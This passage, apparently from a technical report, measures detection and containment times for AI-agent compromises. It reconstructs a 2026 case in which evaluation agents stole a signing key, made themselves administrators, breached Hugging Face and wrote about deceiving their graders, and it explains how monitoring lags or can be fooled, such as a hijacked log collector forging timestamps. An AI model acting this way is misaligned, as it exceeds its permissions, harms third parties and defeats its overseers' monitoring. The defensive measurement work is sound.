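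An abandoned account does nothing by itself, but another agent may pick it up, much as agents had already done with a stolen signing key. On 13 July agents stole the key, which lets anyone who has it create valid administrator credentials, and left it in storage that other agents could read. On 19 July agents running a different model found it and made themselves administrators. Stopping every agent involved in the theft would not have contained the compromise while the key still worked. OpenAI does not say when the key was cancelled, but on 20 July it blocked the agents' environment from accessing the package service.

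Containment also meant stopping many agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The most defensible containment latency is 13 to 36 hours, ending between the deletion at 00:55 on 20 July and the end of that day. A stricter reading of "copies" gives up to ten and a half days, because OpenAI found a leftover version of the model, from the same family, on 29 July. That version had a little traffic, so somebody was still using it, but OpenAI reports no unauthorised action by it. OpenAI had also denied outbound network access to everything in the research environment since 20 July, so if the leftover version ran there, it probably had no way out. A record of the case should include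 both figures and the reason for the difference.

### Hugging Face's two and a half days

For Hugging Face, timing starts when its own systems first leaked something. OpenAI dates that to 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server returned internal files to an agent. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July. Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, puts the recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July.

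The exposure time is then 57 h 36 min. This agrees with Hugging Face's description, "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Some accounts give four and a half days, which also includes the agents' work on other companies' systems. By noze's daily counts, 28% of the roughly 17,600 actions took place before 11 July and 44% on that day. The hourly rate on 11 July was about 2.7 times the average for the rest of the period.

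The 14:14 end point is imperfect. According to noze, that action came after the security team had cut network access, so it may have been a failed attempt, in which case the exposure was slightly shorter. It is also only the last action Hugging Face could recover. The company rebuilt the sequence largely from logs on a machine outside its network that the agents had used as a base, and those logs may have missed later actions.

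Nobody has published the time at which Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday 13 July, and the team detected the intrusion before cutting the network, detection fell between midnight and 14:14 that day. The detection delay was then between 43 h 22 min and 57 h 36 min, and containment took at most 14 h 14 min. If the week began on Sunday, the delay could have been as short as 19 h 22 min.

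It probably mattered that 11 July was a Saturday. After the incident, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Summaries of its timeline agree that the monitoring picked something up in time, but differ on what went wrong next. According to noze, several tools produced signals, but the signals were not correlated during the attack and nobody raised the severity of the alerts. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a commentator's blog post, says the system did correlate the signals but then failed to alert the on-call team.

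In both accounts, an alert with too low a severity caused the gap between t4 and t5, as the shared mailbox did in the invoice example. The fix is better analysis if the signals were never correlated, or a change to the paging rules if they were correlated but nobody was paged. The security training organisation SANS adds that each of the early probes fell below the threshold for escalation, which fits noze's version better. Neither version gives the time of the first signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay came from the detector and how much from the paging.

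Some evidence also suggests that detection came before the agents had finished. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it had to correlate thousands of faint signals "while the agent continued testing new paths".

Tech Trenches dates containment to 16 July, two to three days after the last recovered action. That may be the date of the public statement, or it could reflect the time needed to replace stolen credentials, since Hugging Face had replaced the affected ones by then. The agents had taken many credentials, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. The rest became readable only when analysts reproduced the agents' encoding. A team that replaced only the credentials from the first search would have left most of them valid. Hugging Face also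 began a wider precautionary replacement but has given no completion date. Effective containment may therefore have come later than 13 July, the date of the last known action.

If detection really came on Monday, even an instant reaction would have been too late to protect the test answers. By 17:28 on Sunday 12 July, 36 h 50 min after the first disclosure, the agents had copied a 731 MB private dataset of test material into OpenAI's environment. Another copy had reached a different system a few hours earlier. The time to objective was under 37 hours and the exposure time was nearly 58, so Schwartau's inequality failed by a wide margin. The agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on Monday, so a page on Saturday or Sunday could have prevented that too.

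### What the two companies knew of each other

Hugging Face cut the agents off about six days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July. That ended the exposure for Hugging Face, the victim, but not for OpenAI, the operator, so each company needs its own record.

OpenAI reports that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data, though Willison's chronology dates this to 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help with credentials its agents had taken, and only then learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service, but neither company says when. If Hugging Face already had that address at the first contact, sharing findings could have alerted OpenAI two or three days before its own monitoring did.

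Their records also disagree on some times. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze reports it, has commands running with full privileges on the agents' outside base from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30 and the first confirmed full privileges to 11:34. Because the agents may have had full privileges before OpenAI could confirm it, the Hugging Face time is the safer start. Still, the gap of up to seven and a half hours shows that times given to the minute may not be accurate to the minute. Fortune (2026) notes a correction by Hugging Face about the victim's identity, which does not affect the times. According to the correction, the agents had broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and Modal's own infrastructure was never compromised.

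### Cases with coarser dates

Other compromises from 2026 have even fewer timestamps. Three of those below appear in the same OpenAI report. In one, an agent in an unrelated workload used exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face in May. Another involves the Modal customer. In the third, agents stored stolen data and tools in a user's account at a file-hosting company that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

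Tech Trenches reports that, in the remaining case, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which a model reached the open internet and compromised a real organisation. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

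| Case | Start | Detection | End of access | What can be calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to Hugging Face from another OpenAI workload | 26 May, 20:04 | Not stated | Not stated | No interval |
| Modal customer's application | 9 July, 04:01 or 08:30 | Not stated | Not stated | No interval |
| User account at Organization 1 | 9 July, 18:59 | By OpenAI, after the alert of 19 July | Not stated; agents used it until 13 July | OpenAI's detection delay, at least 9 d 17 h |
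| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | April at the earliest | By 30 July | Not stated | Detection delay, at most about four months |

The internal team that saw forbidden internet access around the date of the May writes may have seen the writes too, but OpenAI doesn't connect the two. It has no evidence linking the writes to the July intrusion.

According to Tech Trenches, two of the three organisations in the Anthropic case had not noticed the breach, so there is no detection time to record for their own monitoring. These cases are on record only because Anthropic looked for them. Entering the date of Anthropic's discovery as the victims' detection date would wrongly imply that the victims had received an alert. An accurate record of all four cases would keep the range or the gap, because a guessed midpoint would later look like a measurement.

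### Would the present monitoring have been faster?

OpenAI has since expanded a system that automatically checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of behavior such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The company claims that if this system had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

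If the breach is taken to be the first disclosure, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come by 04:38 on 10 July, at least nine days before the actual alert. The detection delay, counted from 8 July, would have been at most 52.5 hours instead of 276. Responders would have had more than 24 hours to act. In the actual incident, they began to stop the runs within six hours of the alert and deleted the rogue account within 13. At the same pace, they would probably have protected Hugging Face.

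The claim is plausible. OpenAI found that the models wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the programs that graded them, so a monitor that reads this reasoning would have plenty of evidence. In a separate preliminary experiment, an automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers with its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

But this is OpenAI's own claim, made in retrospect and with very little detail. The company doesn't say which action would have triggered the page, or when. It revised the monitoring after the incident and says that its reviews of past runs became better at finding this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". A detector improved by studying a case should do well on that case, so its success there is little evidence of how it would do on the next one.

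OpenAI gives no false-alarm figure, and it would also help to know how many other times the system would have paged someone that week. Agents in a cyber evaluation are assigned to break into things, so they write about it constantly. A monitor that paged someone for each such agent would have caught this compromise along with hundreds of harmless runs.

A correct, early alert ends the detection delay, but staff still have to stop the agents. On 27 June, on-call staff had a correct alert within about a day of the agents gaining administrator rights, but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If that rule had applied in June, responders might have stopped the run two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, without any new monitoring.

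## Recording the timestamps from the agent to the responder

OpenAI's account of the July intrusion gives no time for six of the ten moments from t1 to t10. Such gaps arise easily because the moments occur in systems belonging to different teams and companies, each with its own log and clock. A team that wants complete figures has to decide in advance what each system will record.

### One tool call from start to finish

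Suppose a customer-service agent runs in a container, a disposable software environment. It reads a planted instruction in a customer's message and at 14:00 copies a payroll file from cloud storage. The call and the response to it leave records in ten places:

| Stage | Time to keep | Identifier that links it to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Model issues the call | Agent, conversation, tool call and trace IDs |
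| Tool gateway | Gateway receives, rules on and forwards the call | Trace ID, plus the request ID in the cloud service's reply |
| Identity provider | Provider issues the token; token expires | Credential ID, tied to the agent and the user |
| Cloud service | Request completes | Request ID and credential ID |
| Host and network sensors | Process starts; connection opens | Container ID and network address |
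| Log delivery | Record arrives; record becomes searchable | Event ID |
| Correlation | Rule runs; alert appears | Alert ID, with the event IDs behind it |
| Alert queue | Alert enters and leaves; severity changes | Alert ID and incident ID |
| Pager | Page goes out, reaches the phone, gets an answer | Incident ID |
| Response program | Command goes out; command takes effect | Incident, agent and credential IDs |

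The trace ID is a number that each program copies into its records as it handles the request. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, documents how to send the trace ID with a tool call.

The chain of records is most likely to break at the cloud service, whose log may have no field for the agent's trace ID. Each record in CloudTrail, the log of calls to Amazon's cloud services, can have a request ID, which AWS says the service also returns to the caller. If the gateway writes that ID next to the trace ID, an investigator can match the two records exactly. Otherwise she has to match them by credential and time, which doesn't work when ten copies of an agent share a credential and each makes a call every two seconds.

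*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design that would avoid this problem for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Each token names both the user and the agent, the gateway logs every call with its decision and trace ID, and a single trace runs from the original request to the last audit record. Nobody has yet measured how well the design works.

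Logging software can follow OpenTelemetry's standards and still leave out some of these identifiers, producing records that nobody can join. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, an open format for log records, makes the trace ID optional. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still in development, defines agent and conversation IDs but requires them only when they apply or are available.

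If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the July revision requires the agent's software to resend the request under a new protocol request ID. The first attempt may already have copied the file, so one decision by the agent can produce two request IDs and two copies. To link the attempts, the runtime should attach the same OpenTelemetry tool call ID to each one. The revision also removes the header that carried a session ID, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, so teams that grouped tool calls by session will need to use the conversation ID instead.

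### Event time and ingestion time

A log record's event time is when the event happened, according to the clock on the machine where it happened. Its ingestion time is when the log system received the record or made it searchable. Azure Monitor, Microsoft's log service, keeps separate times for when the source created a record, when the service received it and when it became searchable. Microsoft warns that the last is approximate.

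Event times belong in t2 and t9 because they show when the agent acted. Ingestion times show when the defenders could have known about it, since no rule can raise an alert about a record that hasn't arrived. An investigator needs both to tell whether a delay came from the detector or from logs arriving late.

Some log systems replace the time of an event with the time its record arrived. Azure Monitor does this when a record arrives more than two days after the event. Suppose a machine goes offline on Monday at 09:00, just after an unauthorised action, and sends its logs on Thursday at 09:00. If an alert reaches the engineer ten minutes later, the detection delay appears to be ten minutes instead of 72 h 10 min. Google Cloud's *OTLP log record to log entry mapping* describes a similar substitution for records that have no event time. A group of records with identical event and arrival times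 is a warning sign if their source normally takes minutes to deliver.

An event time can also mark when an action ended instead of when it began. CloudTrail records the time the request completed, so an export that takes ten minutes gets an event time ten minutes after it started. In that case, the time the gateway forwarded the call is a better t2.

### Clock error

Computers usually keep time with the Network Time Protocol, or NTP, by regularly comparing their clocks with a time server. AWS states that its services generally do this. Small errors remain, and they affect any interval that starts on one machine and ends on another:

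measured interval = true interval + (error of the stopping clock − error of the starting clock)

If each clock is accurate to within 2 seconds, the interval between their timestamps can be wrong by up to 4 seconds. A measured containment latency of 8 seconds could then be anything from 4 to 12 seconds. This error hardly matters when containment takes hours, but it could change whether an automatic response appears to meet a 10-second limit.

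When both moments occur on the same machine, a program should measure the interval with the machine's elapsed-time counter, which doesn't jump when NTP corrects the clock. When they occur on different machines, the team should log each clock's offset from the time server and keep the original timestamps so that anyone can check the correction later. An error of almost exactly a whole number of hours usually means that someone mixed up time zones.

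### How long log delivery takes

Cloud providers document their delivery delays, though mostly as typical values. The figures below come from AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, and Google's page on Workspace, its office software.

| Log | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | About 5 min on average, not guaranteed |
| Azure resource logs | Usually 3 to 10 min |
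| Azure activity logs | 3 to 20 min |
| Google Workspace, logins | A couple of minutes |
| Google Workspace, files in Drive | A couple of minutes |
| Google Workspace, access tokens | A couple of hours |

The difference in delay between the Google logs could matter a great deal for agents. If an agent uses a stolen token to read files in Drive, the file records arrive within minutes, but a rule that also needs the token record can't trigger until that record arrives hours later. *Why do I experience delays in parsing Google Workspace events*, a help page from the log-analysis vendor Panther, shows a Workspace event from 22:39 that Panther's software processed at 01:11 the next day. Google also says some events may never appear, so a missing record does not prove that nothing happened.

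Microsoft's Azure page also gives an average of less than ten seconds to ingest log data. That average can't include the minutes Azure's own services take to send their logs. Anyone comparing products needs to know which part of the delay such a figure covers.

Microsoft's page on log delays gives no routine figure for Entra ID, its identity provider. *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*, on michev.info, records an old Microsoft figure of two minutes at the 95th percentile for audit logs, which Microsoft has since dropped. Microsoft warns that a newly connected log tool may receive nothing for about 24 hours, and that logs may take up to three days to appear in a new Azure Monitor workspace. Turning on logging during an incident could therefore be too late.

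Batching explains much of the delay. In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured a week of CloudTrail deliveries to his security company's accounts. The mean delay was about 2.5 minutes, and the 99th percentile was just over five. Fewer than one event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours.

According to Cox, the first event opens a batch, further events join it, and CloudTrail writes the whole batch after five minutes. In a busy account, events arrive throughout the five minutes and wait half that time on average. In a region with very little activity, an event is usually the only one in its batch and waits the full five minutes, which is what Cox found. He notes that an attacker who wanted to stay undetected for longer would probably pick a quiet region.

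Polling adds a further delay. Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability* describes a collector that requests new records on a schedule and stays somewhat behind the present to catch records that arrive late. If a collector polls every ten minutes for events that are at least five minutes old, even a record that is available immediately waits 5 to 15 minutes.

### A latency budget

In the payroll case, a sensor on the host notices the connection to cloud storage within five milliseconds. But the agent has good reason to connect to storage, and only CloudTrail's record shows which file it read. The rule therefore has to wait for that record. The following times are invented but in line with the delays above:

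| Step | Finished at | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor records the connection | 14:00:00 | 5 ms |
| CloudTrail delivers its record | 14:04:40 | 4 min 40 s |
| Company's log system collects and indexes it | 14:07:10 | 2 min 30 s |
| Correlation rule runs and raises an alert | 14:10:00 | 2 min 50 s |
| Analyst reviews the alert and escalates it | 14:16:00 | 6 min |
| Page reaches the engineer | 14:16:20 | 20 s |
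| Engineer acknowledges | 14:18:20 | 2 min |
| Engineer reads the evidence and issues the command | 14:21:20 | 3 min |
| Command takes effect | 14:22:00 | 40 s |

The analyst can rate alerts but cannot stop an agent, so the agent counts as detected when the page reaches the engineer. The detection delay is 16 min 20 s and the containment latency is 5 min 40 s. At one call every two seconds, the agent makes 660 calls in the combined 22 minutes, and a sensor a thousand times faster would not prevent any of them.

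*Why Your Detection Latency Budget Determines Blast Radius* (Rozen, 2026) makes the same point about fast sensors and recommends recording a timestamp at every handoff. Rozen runs a security company and gives no measured stage times, but the advice is sound. His claim that the slowest stage accounts for most of the total time is true only when one stage is far slower than the rest. Here the slowest stage, the analyst's review, takes 6 of the 22 minutes, so even an instant review would leave 16 minutes.

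Rozen also describes how a correct alert can get stuck in the queue. While a detector is still learning what is normal for a new container, it marks every alert from that container as low-confidence, so the real alert waits among the false ones. The queue has to record both the severity and the time at each step to make this delay visible.

A rule that runs on the gateway's log could have raised the alert within seconds, because the gateway handles the call before the cloud service does. This works only for calls that go through the gateway. Someone who steals the agent's credential can call the cloud service directly, and then the cloud provider's slower log may be the only record.

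### Why stage percentiles do not add

The mean total time equals the sum of the mean stage times when the team calculates them all from the same incidents. Percentiles don't generally add this way. For example, suppose 100 incidents each go through two stages, log delivery and triage. If each stage takes 2 minutes in 96 incidents and 60 minutes in the other 4, each has a mean of 4.32 minutes and a 95th percentile of 2 minutes.

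If the same four incidents are slow at both stages, they take 120 minutes each and the other 96 take 4 minutes each. The 95th percentile of the total is then 4 minutes, which happens to equal the sum of the two stages' 95th percentiles. If different incidents are slow at each stage, eight incidents take 62 minutes each, and the 95th percentile of the total is 62 minutes. The mean total is 8.64 minutes in both cases.

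Adding percentiles can also overstate the total. If each stage is slow in six incidents instead of four, its 95th percentile is 60 minutes, and the two percentiles add up to 120 minutes. But if no incident is slow at both stages, the 95th percentile of the total is still 62 minutes.

Stage percentiles alone therefore can't give the percentile of the total. The team has to subtract the first timestamp from the last for every incident and then take the percentile of the results. Microsoft's sample queries for log delays also calculate the whole delay for each record before they summarise.

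### Missing and altered times

When an identifier is missing, a record has no matching record at the next stage. A team can find these gaps by regularly comparing the request IDs in the gateway's log with those in the provider's. A call in the provider's log that never passed through the gateway deserves immediate attention, because someone may be using a stolen credential.

A negative interval can mean that two clocks are out of sync, or that someone has paired an alert with the wrong attempt after a retry. An investigator should rule out both errors before attributing the interval to an early warning from a blocked attempt.

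Alert times can change after the event. Secureworks notes that Microsoft may update a record, for instance when it refreshes an alert. If a tool keeps only the latest time, an alert can appear to be newer than the page it sent to the responder. Storing every change as a new entry, and never editing an old one, avoids this problem. CloudTrail does something similar for late or corrected records. It adds a field with the reason and, for corrections, the original event's ID.

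Deleting a disposable environment can also delete its logs. Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, which is good for security but leaves little time to collect evidence. Microsoft's collection program uploads its logs every 30 seconds to two minutes, so a machine that exists for 20 seconds may be gone before the first upload. An environment with a recorded start but no log of its own is a sign of this loss. Sending each record out immediately, or delaying deletion until the log system confirms receipt, would prevent it.

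A compromised collector is harder to deal with, because the event times it reports may be false. OpenAI's agents had read credentials belonging to the monitoring tool by the afternoon of 19 July, so the possibility deserves attention. Suppose an agent takes over a collector, holds back the record of a 14:00 action until 17:00, and changes the event time to 17:00. If an alert arrives at 17:10, the detection delay seems to be 10 minutes instead of 3 hours 10 minutes. If the agent had left the event time alone, the three-hour gap between the event and the record's arrival would have exposed the delay.

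An event can't happen after its record arrives, so an arrival time recorded by a machine outside the agent's control gives the latest possible t2. The earliest possible t2 has to come from an independent source, such as the gateway or the cloud provider.

Heartbeats, short messages sent at fixed intervals, reveal when a collector has gone silent. Azure's collector sends one every minute, and Microsoft publishes a query that lists machines by the time since their last heartbeat. But a compromised collector can keep sending heartbeats while withholding everything else. A better test is to send a harmless, numbered event through the whole pipeline and raise an alarm if it doesn't come out at the other end. Cox wonders, but hasn't tested, whether a trivial call every 30 seconds would also shorten CloudTrail's delay in quiet regions by keeping a batch open.

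The most reliable check is to compare the collector's records with a second copy of the log, kept in an account that neither the agent nor the collector can change. AWS lets users check whether anyone has altered a CloudTrail file since delivery, but this can't reveal a call that CloudTrail never recorded. Google doesn't let administrators delete Workspace log data, so an attacker with a stolen administrator account can't erase it, but most of it is available for only six months.

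The comparison has to allow for normal delays. At Cox's rates, a team that made 300,000 calls a day and treated any record that hadn't arrived within ten minutes as missing could get up to 100 false alarms a day. Waiting longer before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the team would also take longer to find a real gap.

### A minimal incident record

The record below covers the payroll case, with all times in UTC. A field without a time should read "did not happen", "not recorded" or "not yet", because a blank could mean any of the three.

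| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Incident ID | INC-212 |
| Agent | IDs of the agent, copy and conversation | support-agent, copy 3, conv-5581 |
| Credential | ID and expiry, never the secret itself | key-40b, expires 15:00:00 |
| First action's identifiers | Trace, tool call and request IDs | trace-9c1, call-77, req-e04 |
| Hostile content readable (t1) | Time and location | 13:58:10, customer's message |
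| First unauthorised action (t2) | Earliest and latest time, with sources | 13:59:59 (gateway) to 14:00:00 (CloudTrail) |
| First trace in a log (t3) | Time and source | 14:00:00, host sensor |
| Record that triggered the alert | Arrival time and searchable time | 14:04:40 and 14:07:10 |
| Alert raised (t4) | Time, rule and severity | 14:10:00, payroll-read, medium |
| Alert delivered (t5) | Time and recipient | 14:16:20, on-call engineer |
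| Acknowledgement (t6) and decision (t7) | Two times | 14:18:20 and 14:21:00 |
| Dismissed alerts | Time and reason for each | Did not happen |
| Containment command (t8) | Time and targets | 14:21:20, key-40b and all copies |
| Last unauthorised action (t9) | Time and source | 14:21:58, CloudTrail |
| Effective containment | Time or range | 14:22:00 |
| Containment verified (t10) | Time and test used | 14:30:00, test call with key-40b refused |
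| Amount of activity | Running total at t2, t5, t8 and t9 | 1, 491, 641 and 660 calls |
| Clock offsets | Error of each clock, if known | Gateway +0.2 s; CloudTrail not recorded |
| Independent copy | Location of the second log | Separate audit account |

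## Measuring delay with planted compromises and replays

Each incident record describes one compromise, and few organisations have enough records to estimate the distribution of delays. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) report that several of their team had seen deployed coding agents misbehave. They still built their test from artificial cases, partly because genuine ones are too rare for statistical analysis.

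The timing of events in real cases is also poorly recorded. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) notes that the complete transcripts and infrastructure records are not public, so outsiders can't fill the gaps in the July timeline. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI from public sources, acknowledges that nobody can validate its methods without real-world data. It recommends that organisations add the typical behaviour of misbehaving AI to their existing red-team exercises.

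A planted compromise is a harmless, authorised imitation of a real compromise. A team starts it deliberately, so the team knows the start time, t2, exactly. The team can repeat the exercise as often as its resources allow, and each run is called a drill.

### How to run a drill

Suppose a company wants to know how soon it would notice a support agent copying personnel files.

1. **Choose the scenarios.** They should cover the ways in which someone could compromise the company's agents, including a stolen token and an agent that exceeds its orders. For planted instructions, *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) uses a user's message, a file in the agent's workspace and content returned by a tool.
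2. **Make them harmless.** The personnel file holds invented salaries, the company owns the address that receives it, and the credential opens nothing else. These limits have to be technical. OpenAI's agents were taking a security test when they broke into Hugging Face, so calling something a test doesn't contain it.
3. **Authorise them.** The owner of every system involved approves the scenario in writing, and a named controller can stop the drill at any time.
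4. **Randomise the start.** A program picks one of the 10,080 minutes in the week.
5. **Keep responders unaware where that is safe.** People who expect a drill watch their screens. The controller steps in before they do anything costly, such as shutting down a service that customers need. If a mistaken shutdown could injure someone, the responders should know in advance.
6. **Set a stopping time.** After 72 hours, say, the program revokes the credential and deletes the decoy.
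7. **Record misses.** The entry should read "not detected after 72 hours". Entering 72 hours as the delay would be wrong, and so would deleting the case, because an estimate of the distribution needs the misses too.

A planted instruction doesn't always produce a compromise. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring coding agents, put hostile instructions into skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular job. The agent carried out the instructions in 18 of 25 runs. In the other seven there was nothing to detect, so counting them as misses would have made the monitor look worse than it was.

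Each attack in that test writes a particular file when its script runs, so the researchers could tell which runs counted. A drill can use the same kind of marker to set t2. If the team needs a compromise in every run, a script can perform the action directly under the agent's account, as *Self-State Attacks* does for some attacks. A script is also safer than a live model because it does only what its author wrote.

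AgentSpy detected 14 of the 18 compromises. In one scenario the script added a hostile address to the settings of Git, a program for managing code, but the agent never sent anything there. This may explain some of the misses.

The same test included 25 control runs without the hostile instruction. AgentSpy raised no alert in these or in the seven runs where the agent ignored the instruction. Controls matter in drills because an alert that would have fired anyway is not a detection. *Self-State Attacks* also pairs runs, keeping the task, tools and model the same and changing only the hostile content. It first tests the sensors by performing harmless operations from the agent's account, such as renaming a file, and then checking whether they appear in the records. Without this test, a team can't tell whether a drill went undetected because the detector was weak or because a log was missing.

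Staff who see a drill every week may be quicker to dismiss a real alert, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June. Staff should treat every alert as real until the controller confirms that its identifiers belong to a drill.

OpenAI has since begun adding "automated probers" that regularly test whether its controls work, and decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. It has described both only in outline. The published experiments on agents mostly stop at the detector's alert, so they don't measure how long the alert waits in a queue or how long it takes to page someone. *Signals in the Noise* proposes a pilot exercise with a company that has deployed agents, which could also time those stages.

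### Nights and weekends

If agents run around the clock but the team drills only during a 40-hour working week, the drills don't cover the other 128 hours (76% of the week), when an alert is most likely to sit unread.

The July intrusion shows how much can happen in that time. Hugging Face reports that the intruder moved into several of its internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

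Office-hours drills could easily have missed the fault at Hugging Face. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *Deviant Machines* (2026), the monitoring combined the first signals correctly but "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the oncall team". This supports Tech Trenches' account over noze's, in which the signals were never combined. During office hours, an analyst might notice the alert on a screen despite its low severity and deal with it, so the drill would succeed without revealing that the alert had failed to page anyone.

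With random starts, about 14 of 59 drills fall in office hours and 45 outside them. A team may want a different split, since night drills wake people up, but then it has to weight the results. Suppose it runs 30 drills in office hours and 30 outside them. The alert reaches an engineer within an hour in all 30 of the office-hours drills and in 18 of the others. The pooled result is 48 out of 60, or 80%. Weighted by share of the week, it is

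0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 60% ≈ 70%

Some agents are busier at certain hours, so drills spread evenly across the week would give too much weight to their quiet periods. One way to correct for this is to pick a random tool call from the previous month's log and start the drill on the same weekday at the same time.

### AEGIS and the half-second delay

The compromise must also start at a random time relative to the detector's schedule. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested AEGIS, a system that watches AI agents on shared scientific computing clusters. A sensor in the operating system records the files an agent opens, the programs it runs and the addresses it contacts. By default, the sensor sends a signed bundle of this evidence once a second to a verifier, which compares it with a list of what the agent's task permits.

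The researchers ran four classes of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12:

| Attack | Median delay | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in shared storage | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
| Hostile text left by another user's job on the same machine | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool that returns hidden instructions | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
| Two agents that pass data between them and send it out | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

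The four attacks are very different, but their detection times match to within a fraction of a millisecond. Li and colleagues explain that this is because they injected the attacks midway through the interval covered by a bundle.

Let T be the checking interval, u the time from the start of the interval to the unauthorised action, and c the processing time after the check. An attack that the next check catches has a delay of

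delay = T − u + c

With T = 1,000 ms and u = 500 ms, the delay is 500 ms plus c, so c must be about 0.2 ms. The other 500 ms comes from the researchers' choice of u. That choice also accounted for nearly all of the delay at other settings, which was 50.2 ms for an interval of 100 ms and 5.00 seconds for an interval of 10 seconds.

A real attack can begin at any point in the interval. If every value of u is equally likely, the delay is spread evenly between c and T + c:

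| At a one-second interval | Starts at the midpoint | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest delay | 500 ms | Almost 0 |
| Median | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| 95th percentile | 500 ms | 950 ms |
| Longest delay | 500 ms | 1,000 ms |

The published median is therefore about right for random starts too, but the tail is missing. Half a second will rarely matter, but the same mistake is more serious with a detection rule that runs every hour on the hour. If a team starts all its drills ten minutes before the hour, it will measure a ten-minute delay each time, while random starts would give a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 57 minutes. CloudTrail's five-minute batches and scheduled log collectors can cause the same error.

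The data figures probably reflect how much the attacks had to send, so a faster detector might not have prevented any of that data from being sent. When Li and colleagues ran the attacks in a separate simulated test, the agents sent almost the same amounts as before, at 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes.

### Replaying a recorded intrusion

In a replay, a team feeds the log of an earlier intrusion to a detector one action at a time and records the number of the action at which an alert fires. The team doesn't have to stage a new attack and can test several detectors on the same case.

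*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) gives two small examples in which the agent departs from its task at step 5. In the first, the agent adds an unrequested command while changing a browser's security settings, and the monitor fires at the same step, a delay of zero steps. In the second, the agent keeps going after it has set the computer's volume as asked. No single step looks bad enough to trigger an alert, but the small deviations add up and the monitor fires at step 6, a delay of one step.

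Felicia and colleagues tested detectors on a larger scale. They had language models write 9,429 records of coding agents at work, based on 127 patterns of incident, and marked the first unauthorised step in every bad run. Each detector saw one step at a time, before it took effect, and could not look ahead. Only its first alert counted. The main results come from 108 bad runs and 108 matching clean ones:

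| Detector | Bad runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Mean delay in steps | Alerts in bad runs that came 0 to 3 steps after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | −0.4 | 89% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | −5.0 | 23% |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | −5.3 | 8% |

The text patterns flag most of the bad runs, but on average their alerts come five steps before anything has gone wrong. Flagging a random step would put 24% of alerts in the right window, slightly more than the patterns did.

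A negative delay here usually means a false alarm on an innocent step. Setting negative delays to zero would count these false alarms as perfect detections. Zero is the right delay for an early warning from a blocked attack, because that alert correctly points to a compromise. Counting only the first alert makes sense if it would stop the agent. If staff would dismiss it and let the agent continue, the replay should run until the first correct alert.

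Short recordings limit the delay a test can measure. The runs in StepShield average 12.7 steps, so a detector can't be hundreds of steps late. *StepSafe* (2026), which times alerts against the step that does the harm, finds the same problem in the benchmarks it uses and calls for longer, more realistic ones. It leaves runs without a verified time mark out of its timing results but still uses them to measure how many attacks a monitor catches.

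A replay collection can also mislead if its compromised runs are all longer than its clean ones, because a monitor could then tell them apart by length alone. *RESCUE* (2026), which tests monitors for robots, has a similar problem. All 262 failures in its collection end when the robot runs out of time after 220 steps, and a score based only on running time separated failures from successes perfectly.

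The team needs the original timestamps to convert action numbers into elapsed time. Suppose the first unauthorised action is number 112 in the log, the alert fires at number 140, and the agent took an action every two seconds. The detector's delay is then 28 actions, or 56 seconds. This excludes log delivery and paging, which may take much longer. The team would have to replay the records through the whole pipeline at their original pace to include those delays.

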